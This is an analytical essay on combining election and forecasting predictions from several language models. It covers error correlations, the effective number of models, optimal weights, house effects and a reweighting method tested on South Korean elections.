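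## Error correlation across 568 forecasting questions

Measuring an error correlation takes many results, and forecasting sites have hundreds of yes-or-no questions with known answers. Spiro put 568 of them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77. This correlation is weak evidence of a shared partisan lean, and part of it comes from how the error on a yes-or-no question is defined. If errors in election predictions were that closely correlated, averaging the models would do little to reduce them.

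### Three models and a human crowd

The questions came from the forecasting site Metaculus and resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each had forecasts from at least 20 people. The models were given each question with some background text and had to answer with a single number and no explanation. The table gives each model's mean signed error and its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

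| | Lean toward "yes" (points) | Brier score, all 568 questions | Brier score, 414 questions without likely leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +11.8 | 0.183 | 0.242 |
| Claude Sonnet | +7.1 | 0.161 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +14.0 | 0.182 | 0.248 |
| Metaculus community | | 0.084 | 0.100 |

The pairwise error correlations were 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

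Spiro ran the models in 2025, so they may have learned some of the answers in training. To check for this, Spiro flagged the 154 questions that all three models got right with more than 95 percent confidence. Without those questions, the mean correlation is 0.78, so leaked answers don't explain it. But the check is crude, because it misses answers that only one or two models had memorized and throws out questions that were simply easy. The community's Brier score works out to about 0.04 on the flagged questions, compared with 0.10 on the rest, so people found them easier too.

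All three models leaned toward "yes", but not for partisan reasons. A model that overestimates "yes" will overstate the chances of whichever candidate the question names, Hill or Reed. When asking a model for a candidate's chances, it therefore helps to ask about both candidates and check that the answers add up to about 100 percent. The lean varied by topic, from 7 points on geopolitics to 25 on technology.

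### Three models worth 1.2

The variance formula for an average of correlated errors leads to a convenient summary, the *effective number of models*. This is the number of equally accurate models with independent errors whose average would be as good:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

For Spiro's three models this gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that for a positive correlation the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.77 this limit is 1.3. Spiro gives 1.3 as the figure for three models, but it is the figure for an unlimited number.

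Averaging would have helped here, even with an effective number of only 1.2. The scores, leans and correlations that Spiro reports imply that a simple average of the three models would have had a Brier score of about 0.150 on all the questions, better than Claude's 0.161. On the 414 questions without likely leaks, it would have scored about 0.20, compared with Claude's 0.212. (The second figure is approximate because Spiro gives the leans only for the full set.) The average does better than Claude because the models are almost equally accurate. When two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them beats the better model as long as the other's typical error is less than 1.11 times as large, and GPT-4o's is only 1.07 times Claude's. Still, the average closes only about a seventh of the gap between Claude and the human community.

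### Why even perfect forecasters have correlated errors

Each error is a probability minus the outcome, so any two models' errors contain the same outcome. Writing $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the two predictions and $o$ for the outcome,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(p_A-o,\;p_B-o)=\operatorname{Cov}(p_A,p_B)-\operatorname{Cov}(p_A,o)-\operatorname{Cov}(p_B,o)+\operatorname{Var}(o).$$

The last term has nothing to do with the models, and it is large. If half the questions resolve "yes", it equals 0.25.

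Suppose two forecasters know nothing about any question and always answer 50 percent, give or take some independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. Their predictions are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, so the first three terms are zero and the covariance is 0.25. Each forecaster's error variance is 0.25 plus the noise, 0.0025. The correlation is therefore

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.0025}\approx 0.99.$$

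Even with 20 points of noise, the error correlation is 0.86, higher than for any of Spiro's pairs. These forecasters have no beliefs about the questions, so shared beliefs can't explain the correlation.

The same thing happens with perfect forecasters. If two forecasters both know that an event has a 30 percent chance, and it happens, both are off by 70 points. Their errors are identical on every question, so the correlation is 1, even though neither has made a mistake.

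A correlation of 0.77 could thus come partly from chance, partly from ignorance, and partly from mistaken beliefs that the models share. Only the shared mistaken beliefs could include a partisan lean. However, the cause of the correlation doesn't affect how much averaging helps. Averaging two perfect forecasters brings no improvement, and neither does averaging two who both predict 50 percent.

The community forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much of the correlation is chance. If the community's probabilities are accurate and the models have no information the community lacks, chance contributes about 0.084, the community's Brier score, to every variance and covariance. Subtracting it lowers the mean correlation from 0.77 to about 0.5, or to about 0.6 on the questions without likely leaks. Neither assumption is quite true, but the estimate suggests that the models also depart from the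 crowd in similar ways. Spiro attributes these errors to the human writing the models learned from. In the years before ChatGPT, human forecasters' leans on five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' leans on the same topics, though five topics are too few to confirm this explanation.

A simple improvement would be to calculate the correlation separately for questions that resolved "yes" and those that resolved "no". The outcome is then constant within each group, so it no longer affects the correlation. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) makes a similar correction for models that judge the same answers repeatedly. When it pools correct and incorrect answers, two of the models appear to have much more strongly correlated judgments than the others, but the difference disappears when it separates the two kinds of answers. Separating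 the forecasting questions would bring the correlation down to zero for the two forecasters who always say about 50 percent, but it would still be 1 for the two perfect forecasters, since they would still give identical probabilities.

### A better measure for vote shares

Errors on vote shares also contain a shared term, the actual result. If a candidate does surprisingly well, every model's error on that candidate shifts by the same amount. It therefore helps to split model $i$'s error in race $r$ as in Krogh and Vedelsby's identity,

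$$e_{ir} = m_r + d_{ir},$$

where $m_r$ is the models' mean error in that race and $d_{ir}$ is the model's deviation from it. *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* (2022) uses a similar split for economists, who tend to overstate or understate growth together because they rely on the same public information.

Subtracting the mean error removes the actual result, since $d_{ir}$ is the model's prediction minus the average prediction. The correlation between two models' deviations shows whether they tend to fall on the same side of the average prediction and, like the spread, can be calculated before the election. The deviations in each race add up to zero, which pushes their correlations below zero. If the deviations of all $n$ models are equally large, the average correlation is $-1/(n-1)$, so we use that as the baseline. With only two models, the correlation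 is always −1 and therefore provides no information about them.

In FlockVote's Georgia and Pennsylvania simulations, the deviations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have a correlation of 0.98, compared with a baseline of −0.2 for the six models. Including both in an ensemble is close to counting one model twice. However, this correlation is based on only four conditions in two states, and a proper test would need dozens of races.

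The deviations can't reveal an error that all the models share, so the mean errors need reporting too. One useful summary is the fraction of the models' average squared error that is left after averaging:

$$S=\frac{\sum_r m_r^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_r\sum_i e_{ir}^2}.$$

If the models are equally accurate and their errors center on zero, $S$ should be about $1/n_{\text{eff}}$. Unlike a correlation, $S$ also reflects any constant lean that all the models share. The table gives $S$ for the two-party errors in Kang's two-candidate Korean simulation and in FlockVote, and for Spiro's questions.

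| Predictions | Models | Squared error left after averaging | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia 2024, neutral background, second set | 6 | 17% | 17% |
| South Korea 2025 | 4 | 18% | 25% |
| Georgia 2024, neutral background, first set | 6 | 30% | 17% |
| Georgia 2024, no background | 6 | 31% | 17% |
| Pennsylvania 2024, neutral background | 6 | 51% | 17% |
| Spiro's 568 questions | 3 | 85% | 33% |

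Averaging removed far more of the error in these vote shares than it would have on Spiro's questions. Each election row covers only one race, so the result depends heavily on how the models' leans happened to line up. The average can also be inaccurate even when the percentage is low. The Korean average was still more than 5 points off because the individual errors were so large.

### When two models are both wrong

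Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided some of these problems by using multiple-choice questions and counting how often two models picked the same answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed in 60 percent of these cases, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they agreed in 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random.

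Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or were built on the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for having the same developer. If this holds for elections, a forecaster who picks only the most accurate models will also tend to pick models that make similar mistakes.

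The measure doesn't carry over to a two-candidate race, where there is only one wrong winner and any two models that are wrong must agree. Its baseline is also questionable because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two models could independently choose the same one.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, develop this objection. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers.) Any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement to expect from independent models. If some questions are easier than others, even independent models will tend to get the same ones right. When Jo and colleagues reanalyzed both leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty, the excess correlation shrank greatly, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

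That doesn't prove the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the correlation among them nearly disappeared, because the method treated questions they all got wrong as hard. When the researchers added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. The researchers also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. They advise justifying the baseline and the choice of models and questions, then checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

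*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoids this circularity by using disagreement among people to measure difficulty. Nine models judged how the two sentences in a pair relate, and 100 people had labeled each pair. Kohli treated a pair as hard if people disagreed about its label. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, but it fell to 0.06 when each model's errors were shuffled among pairs of similar difficulty. Human disagreement therefore explains little of this correlation, though some pairs may be hard for models and easy for people. By the formula above, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was 0.2 points more accurate than the best single model on one data set and 2.5 to 6.5 points less accurate on two others.

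In elections, a hard question is a race, such as Makerfield, where the usual indicators are misleading. A statistical model with a difficulty term might attribute the six models' shared overestimate of Reform to the race, which would make the models look independent. That may be the right conclusion for someone studying whether AI models are becoming too alike, but it doesn't help a forecaster, because averaging the six forecasts would still have given the wrong winner.

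### Do mixed ensembles forecast better?

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early evidence for averaging. Twelve models, now long outdated, forecast 31 questions from a live Metaculus tournament, so none could have known the answers. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.20, against 0.19 for a crowd of 925 people, but 31 questions were too few to rule out a sizable difference between the two. Individually, the models averaged about 0.23, so combining them helped, but GPT-4 alone scored 0.15. Here too the models leaned toward "yes", with an average forecast of 57 percent when only 45 percent of the questions resolved that way.

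A much larger study finds that the average of two models usually does at least as well as the better one. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used forecasts from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting ability. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups that had answered the same questions, and combined pairs that excluded each group's best model. The simple average did at least as well as both of its members in 66 percent of the 1,121 pairs, but matched or beat the group's best model in only 6 percent. Half the groups had at least one pair that matched or beat the best model, but Peng and colleagues identified these pairs by their scores on the test questions, which a forecaster could not do in advance.

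Peng and colleagues give separate results for politics only for weighted combinations of models, with the weights fitted to other questions. A pair weighted this way matched or beat the best single model in 22 percent of cases in politics and 82 percent in finance. They suggest that finance left more room for improvement, because even the best models there did little better than always answering 50 percent. Some of the gain may also come from correcting a lean toward "yes", since in all twelve political groups the most accurate of these pairs had weights that added up to less than 1, which lowers the forecasts overall. "Politics" on ForecastBench is a broad category, so these results don't show how well the pairs would predict a vote share.

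In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) asked which models are worth combining. They used 113 Metaculus questions to test Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller model they had trained to forecast. They measured diversity by comparing the models' probabilities with each other, without using the outcomes. GPT-5, Kimi and Gemini gave similar forecasts, while Grok and the smaller model differed more.

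The best combination of five forecasts used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. On a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, leaving out Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points, though Grok ranked only third in accuracy by itself. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could substitute for the other. These differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination using the same 113 questions on which they scored it.

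Extra forecasts from a single model can also help if they vary more than Claude's simulated American votes did. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that averaging independent forecasts from its system greatly improved accuracy, but adding more after the first handful helped little.

Two other recent tests are less encouraging. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) had models rank business ventures before anyone knew how they would turn out. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking correlated with the results at 0.74, beating both the top three models combined and all 20 combined. Combining Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, another strong model, raised the correlation to 0.77, but that difference could be due to chance.

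In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested 15 models without web search on 94 prediction-market questions, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. The simple average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50 percent every time. Averaging can't supply information that none of the models has, and even the most accurate method in the study, a combination with fitted weights, scored only 0.241.

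Douven also shows that choosing a model by its record can be misleading when answers have leaked. Claude Opus 4.6 was the second most accurate of the 15 models on an overlapping set of 208 questions, many of which resolved before some models' training ended, but it was ninth on the 94 clean questions. The average of five small models had a Brier score 36 percent worse than the average of ten large commercial models on the 208 questions, but only 9 percent worse on the clean ones.

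## Choosing, weighting and correcting the models in an ensemble

A forecaster combining predictions from several models can leave some out, give some more weight than others, and correct each for its usual error before averaging. All of this requires knowing something about the models' errors in advance, and there are few past elections from which to estimate them.

### Choosing a pair

Kang's four models make six possible pairs for South Korea's 2025 presidential election, in which Lee's actual two-party share was 54.5 percent.

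| Pair | Average prediction for Lee | Error | Error of the pair's better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE and DeepSeek | 52.7 | −1.9 | +9.2 |
| EXAONE and Llama | 57.3 | +2.7 | −12.9 |
| EXAONE and Qwen3 | 51.5 | −3.1 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3 and DeepSeek | 62.5 | +8.0 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3 and Llama | 67.1 | +12.6 | +6.8 |
| Llama and DeepSeek | 68.3 | +13.8 | +9.2 |

Averaging two models' predictions always gives a smaller error than either model alone when one of them is EXAONE, and otherwise always gives a larger error than the better of the two. A pair chosen at random misses by 7.0 points on average, slightly more than Qwen3 alone (6.8) and clearly more than averaging all four models (5.3).

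A forecaster could hardly have picked EXAONE as the conservative model from Kang's simulations of earlier elections, because they don't clearly mark it as one. Fewer of EXAONE's simulated moderates than Qwen3's voted for the progressive side in the presidential elections of 2017 (91 percent against 95) and 2022 (28 against 45), but more did so in the parliamentary elections of 2020 (67 against 56) and 2024 (63 against 44). A forecaster who looked only at presidential elections would have guessed right about 2025, but from just two races, one of which showed almost no difference.

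Another approach is to ignore past results and average the two models that disagree most. In Korea, these were EXAONE and Llama, whose average missed by only 2.7 points. But two models can disagree widely and still err in the same direction. In Makerfield, the highest and lowest predictions of Reform's share were 80.5 and 38.5 percent, and their average was 25 points too high because even the lowest prediction was above the real result.

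Choosing the most accurate models doesn't always produce the best panel either. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that it would if models' errors were independent. When errors are correlated, this rule can fail, since the second most accurate model may mostly repeat the first one's mistakes. For example, in a forecasting test by Aitchison and colleagues, mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro raised the score by at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Adding their own specially trained model, whose forecasts differed more, raised it by about 2.7 points.

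### Median and majority vote

The median is the usual protection against one extreme prediction, but it can largely ignore the only model that leans the other way. The four Korean predictions for Lee were 41.6, 61.3, 63.7 and 72.9 percent. Their median, 62.5, is 8.0 points too high, while their mean is 5.3 points too high. EXAONE's 41.6 lowers the mean considerably, but the median would be the same if EXAONE had predicted 60.

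This doesn't make the mean better in general. In FlockVote's four sets of results from Georgia and Pennsylvania, the mean and median of the six models never differ by more than about a point. Wang and colleagues find little consensus in fifty years of research on whether the mean or the median forecasts better. On Douven's questions, the mean of the language models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, better than the median's 0.343. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, the mean of four models scored 0.219, the median 0.215, and the best single model 0.217.

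A majority vote counts only how many models predict each side will win. In the five presidential and parliamentary elections Kang studied, a majority of the four models predicted the right winner three times, and the models split evenly in 2022 and 2024. The simple average breaks such ties because it also uses the size of each predicted lead. It was right in 2024 and wrong in 2022. An odd number of models would prevent ties in a two-candidate race, but a majority vote would still treat a one-point predicted lead the same as a thirty-point lead.

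### Weights from past errors

Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for two forecasts in 1969. Suppose the errors of both forecasts center on zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$. If the first forecast gets weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the variance of the combined error is

$$w^2\sigma_1^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_2^2+2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

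$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

The table applies the formula to a model with a typical error of 6 points and another with a typical error of 8.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the better model | Typical error, best weights | Typical error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.59 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
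| 0.8 | 1.10 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

When the models tend to err in opposite directions, the best weights are close to equal and barely more accurate than equal weights. When the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best weight for the worse model is negative. Both models then usually err in the same direction, the worse one by more, so the gap between their predictions helps estimate the better model's error. But this weighting is barely more accurate than using the better model alone, which has a typical error of 6.0.

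In practice, forecasters have to estimate the weights from past errors, and in many studies the estimated weights then lose to equal ones. Economists call this the *forecast combination puzzle*. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, blame the error in estimating weights from small samples. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, work out what that error costs. Let $V$ be the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. If the estimated weight is right on average and independent of the new forecasts, its randomness adds

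$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w)\,V$$

to the variance of the combined error. Using equal weights instead of the best ones adds $(w^*-\tfrac12)^2\,V$. Estimated weights therefore win only if their standard error is smaller than the distance between the best weight and one half.

For two models with typical errors of 6 and 8 and no correlation, the best weight on the more accurate model is 0.64, which is 0.14 above an equal weight. A forecaster who knows that the correlation is zero, and estimates only the sizes of the errors, gets a standard error on that weight of about 0.2 from five past races and 0.14 from about ten. Estimating the correlation too would take more races, which is why Smith and Wallis support the common advice to ignore correlations when setting weights. Estimated weights also depend on the errors continuing to behave as they did before. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*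 (2015) lists sudden changes in the process being forecast as another reason that estimated weights perform erratically.

Putting all the weight on the model with the best record works badly in Kang's data. Choosing the model for each of the five elections by the lowest average MAE in the other four selects Qwen3 four times and DeepSeek for 2022, when DeepSeek misses by 20.7 points. The selected models have an average MAE of 10.2 points, worse than the 8.9 expected from picking a model at random and the 6.1 for the simple average of the models' predictions.

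Fitted weights do better when there are hundreds of past questions to fit them on. Peng and colleagues used about 500 to 1,500 questions per group of models. Their fitted combination did at least as well as both of its members in 96 percent of pairs, compared with 66 percent for equal weights. Increasing the number of models from two to five helped little. With 160 training questions, Douven's fitted combination of 15 models had a Brier score 23 percent lower than the simple average, although it gave the better forecast on only about half of the individual questions. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights. The size of a model's weight tended to increase with the independence of its errors and was almost unrelated to its accuracy.

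No forecaster has 160 comparable national elections. The hundreds of districts in one parliamentary election aren't a substitute, because a national swing that the models miss affects them all. But a handful of elections also can't prove that weighting doesn't work. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that weighting schemes are hard to distinguish with the usual accuracy tests, because variation in the underlying forecasts can hide even large differences caused by the weights.

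The more important decision may be how much weight to give the models relative to other evidence. *ForecastGym* blended the mean of its four models with prediction-market prices. The Brier score was 0.176 for the market alone, 0.179 with 20 percent weight on the models, and 0.189 with equal weight on each, which implies that the best weight for the models was zero.

### How Kang's correction works

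Kang tries something more ambitious than weighting whole models, by changing how much each simulated voter counts. The method is called OSLR, for Orientation × Sido Logistic Reweighting (a *sido* is one of South Korea's 17 provinces and large cities). It starts after the models have cast all their simulated votes and doesn't change any of them. Voter $i$ receives a weight

$$w_i\propto\exp\left(\beta_{\text{model, orientation}}+\beta_{\text{orientation, province}}\right).$$

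The first term depends on which model simulated the voter and on the voter's orientation (progressive, moderate or conservative). The second depends on the voter's orientation and province, but not on the model. With four models, three orientations and 17 provinces, there are 12 + 51 = 63 numbers to learn. The program rescales the weights so that each model's electorate keeps its original size, adds up the weighted votes, and averages the four models' vote shares with equal weight.

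The program chooses the 63 numbers to minimize the squared errors in the candidates' shares across the training elections, plus a penalty that grows with the square of each $\beta$. If every $\beta$ is zero, all voters count the same and OSLR gives exactly the simple average, so the penalty keeps the result close to that average unless the past results strongly support departing from it. With Kang's penalty, the 63 numbers can fit the data about as freely as seven unrestricted ones. Candidates' names don't affect the weights, so the correction can't simply learn to favor Lee Jae-myung, and it works for candidates who have never run before.

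In EXAONE's prediction for 2025, counting each progressive voter twice would raise Lee's share from about 41 percent to 53.5, close to his actual 54.5. But only 32 percent of EXAONE's moderates would be voting for him, when the right figure is about 59, so the total would be nearly right because two errors cancel. The same weights would also apply to the parliamentary elections, where EXAONE had correctly predicted that the progressive party would win without extra progressive votes.

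### Does the correction beat a simple average?

Kang tests OSLR by cross-validation, predicting each of the five elections after fitting OSLR on the other four. The table gives the MAE in percentage points.

| Election left out | Best single model | Simple average | OSLR | Right winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 presidential | 7.9 | 11.7 | 11.8 | Both |
| 2020 parliamentary | 4.1 | 4.7 | 2.4 | Both |
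| 2022 presidential | 2.1 | 7.0 | 5.5 | Neither |
| 2024 parliamentary | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.8 | Simple average only |
| 2025 presidential | 7.1 | 5.8 | 4.7 | Both |
| Average | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.8 | Simple average 4 of 5, OSLR 3 of 5 |

OSLR improves the predictions for three elections but makes the 2024 prediction much worse, changing it from nearly perfect to picking the wrong winner. Its average advantage is 0.25 points before rounding, but the differences between elections imply a standard error of about 1 point, so the advantage could easily be chance.

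The reported MAE is also slightly too low. Kang tried seven penalty strengths and reported the lowest cross-validated MAE, which tends to be low partly by chance. A fair test would choose the penalty strength for each election using only the other four.

A permutation test casts more doubt on OSLR. Kang took the 2020 election, where OSLR's gain was largest, and refitted the correction 100 times after shuffling which results belonged to which training election. If OSLR learns the models' real errors, shuffling should make the correction much worse. The real fit had an error of 2.36 points and the shuffled fits averaged 2.80, but the real fit ranked at the 56th percentile, so about half of the shuffled fits did at least as well. Even the average shuffled fit was far better than the simple average, which had an error of 4.7 points. Most of the improvement in 2020 therefore can't come from matching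 each simulation with its true result. Kang interprets the test as a sign that the penalty, rather than the data, mainly prevents overfitting.

The cleanest test is the 2022 local election, when South Koreans chose the heads of all 17 provinces and large cities, because Kang did not use it to fit OSLR or choose the penalty. OSLR's MAE for the parties' national vote shares was 1.57 points, against 2.29 for the simple average. Both picked the right party in 12 of the 17 contests, but neither predicted that the conservative People Power Party would win overall. EXAONE alone did better than either, with an MAE of 0.54 points and 15 correct contests.

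Those small MAEs are hard to interpret, because the conservatives won the national vote by 54 percent to 44. If a prediction put the wrong party ahead in votes, its errors on the two parties must add up to at least 10 points. Its MAE could then be 1.57 only if it averaged over seven or more parties, most of them with tiny shares and errors. If "winner" instead means the party that won the most provinces, the predicted vote shares could be much closer to the truth. OSLR had the smaller error in either case, but this is one election.

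Kang suggests using OSLR only when the models disagree strongly and keeping the simple average otherwise. Under this rule, OSLR would not have made the 2024 predictions worse. But Kang based the rule on these same results, so only new elections can test it.

### Subtracting a known lean

Polling analysts have long dealt with a similar problem. Each polling firm's results tend to lean in one direction because of how it finds, questions and weights its respondents, a lean known as the firm's *house effect*. *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (Jackman, 2005) estimates house effects from 66 polls by five firms before Australia's 2004 federal election. The method treats each poll result as the sum of true support that day, the firm's house effect and sampling error. True support can change from day to day, but its final value is set to the election result.

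Four of the five firms understated support for the conservative Coalition by 1.1 to 5.7 points, and the fifth was almost exactly right. The average house effect was −2.8 points. Without the election result, the method can't separate true support from the firms' leans, since the poll numbers would be the same if every firm were 3 points too low or if the Coalition were 3 points less popular. One way around this is to assume that the leans cancel out across firms. Jackman did so in a version written before the election, and the result refuted the assumption.

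Comparing language models with one another also doesn't reveal an error they all share. If the estimated leans have to add up to zero, subtracting each model's lean from its prediction doesn't change the simple average. This correction is still useful when the panel changes. For instance, if one model refuses to answer on some days, the correction stops the average from jumping each time that model drops out.

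Past elections can reveal a lean that models share if it persists from one election to the next, but Qwen3's lean did not persist. The table shows Qwen3's error on the progressive side's share of the two-party vote in Kang's simulations of five South Korean elections, before and after subtracting its average error in the other four.

| Election | Error | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 presidential | +9.1 | +10.3 |
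| 2020 parliamentary | −5.0 | −7.4 |
| 2022 presidential | −1.9 | −3.5 |
| 2024 parliamentary | −4.4 | −6.7 |
| 2025 presidential | +6.8 | +7.3 |
| Average size | 5.5 | 7.0 |

The correction makes every prediction worse. But the errors in the two parliamentary elections are almost the same, so using either one to correct the other would leave an error of only 0.6 points. The simulated voters chose between party labels in those elections and between named people in presidential elections. A lean may well be stable when the task stays the same, but two elections are too few to establish that.

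House effects in polls can shift too. *estimated house effects biases of pre election surveys from different pollsters* (2020) describes its estimates of these effects as very noisy and valid only for the current campaign. Even within one Brazilian presidential election, two firms' leans almost vanished between the first round and the runoff, according to Good Authority's *house effects in brazilian polling*.

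### When a new version replaces a model

When a polling firm changes its methods, its house effect may change too. *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) allowed one pollster's house effect to change from the date it added an online sample. Updating a language model to a new version can be a much bigger change, and it may happen several times between two elections.

A correction learned from one version of a model can make a later version's predictions worse. FlockVote tested two versions of Qwen-Max, released five months apart, on the same simulated voters. Across the four sets of results from Georgia and Pennsylvania, the April 2024 version's errors on Harris's two-party share averaged −0.8 points, and the September version's averaged +8.1. In one set from Georgia, the April version understated her share by 4.5 points. Applying a 4.5-point correction to the September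 version would have increased its error from 10.4 to 14.9 points. OSLR has the same weakness, because 12 of its 63 numbers belong to particular models and have to be learned again for each new version.

A researcher can cheaply test a new language model on an old election within an hour, whereas a polling firm can't go back and survey the voters of 2017 with its new methods. But the new model's training data probably includes the result, so the lean measured on a famous old election could be smaller than the lean in the next one.

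### Protection, openness and balance

The best argument for a simple average is that it protects people who can't tell which model to trust. In Korea, choosing the model with the best past record seemed sensible but turned out badly. But averaging is guaranteed only to do at least as well as a random pick would be expected to do, and in Makerfield it was barely better.

Averaging can also hide what the individual models predicted. The average of Qwen3 and EXAONE gave Lee 51.5 percent in 2025, which suggests a close race, although the two models had predicted opposite landslides. The average also hides how much the result depends on the choice of models. If EXAONE had been unavailable, averaging the other three models would have raised Lee's predicted share from 59.9 to 66.0 percent. Forecasters can easily address both problems by publishing each model's prediction, with its version and prompt,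 beside the average. Readers can then see the disagreement and, after the election, calculate each model's signed error.

If a panel pairs left-leaning models with right-leaning ones based on their answers to political questionnaires, there is no reason to expect their prediction errors to cancel. *Which polls are biased toward Harris or Trump?* similarly distinguishes polling firms' statistical bias from their politics, which don't always match. If the panel pairs models by their past prediction errors, the errors will cancel only if the leans are opposite, about equal in size, and last until the next election. EXAONE's and Qwen3's leans in 2025 were opposite but far from equal.

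Balancing a panel by its current predictions is even worse, because pairing each model that predicts a left-wing win with one that predicts a right-wing win pulls the average toward a tie. That works well in a close race like Korea's, where the two-party result was within 5 points of even. But in Makerfield, Burnham won 61 percent of the two-party vote, and a panel balanced between him and Kenyon would have missed the landslide. A news organization might still want such a panel so that neither side can accuse it of favoritism, but that is no reason to expect smaller errors.
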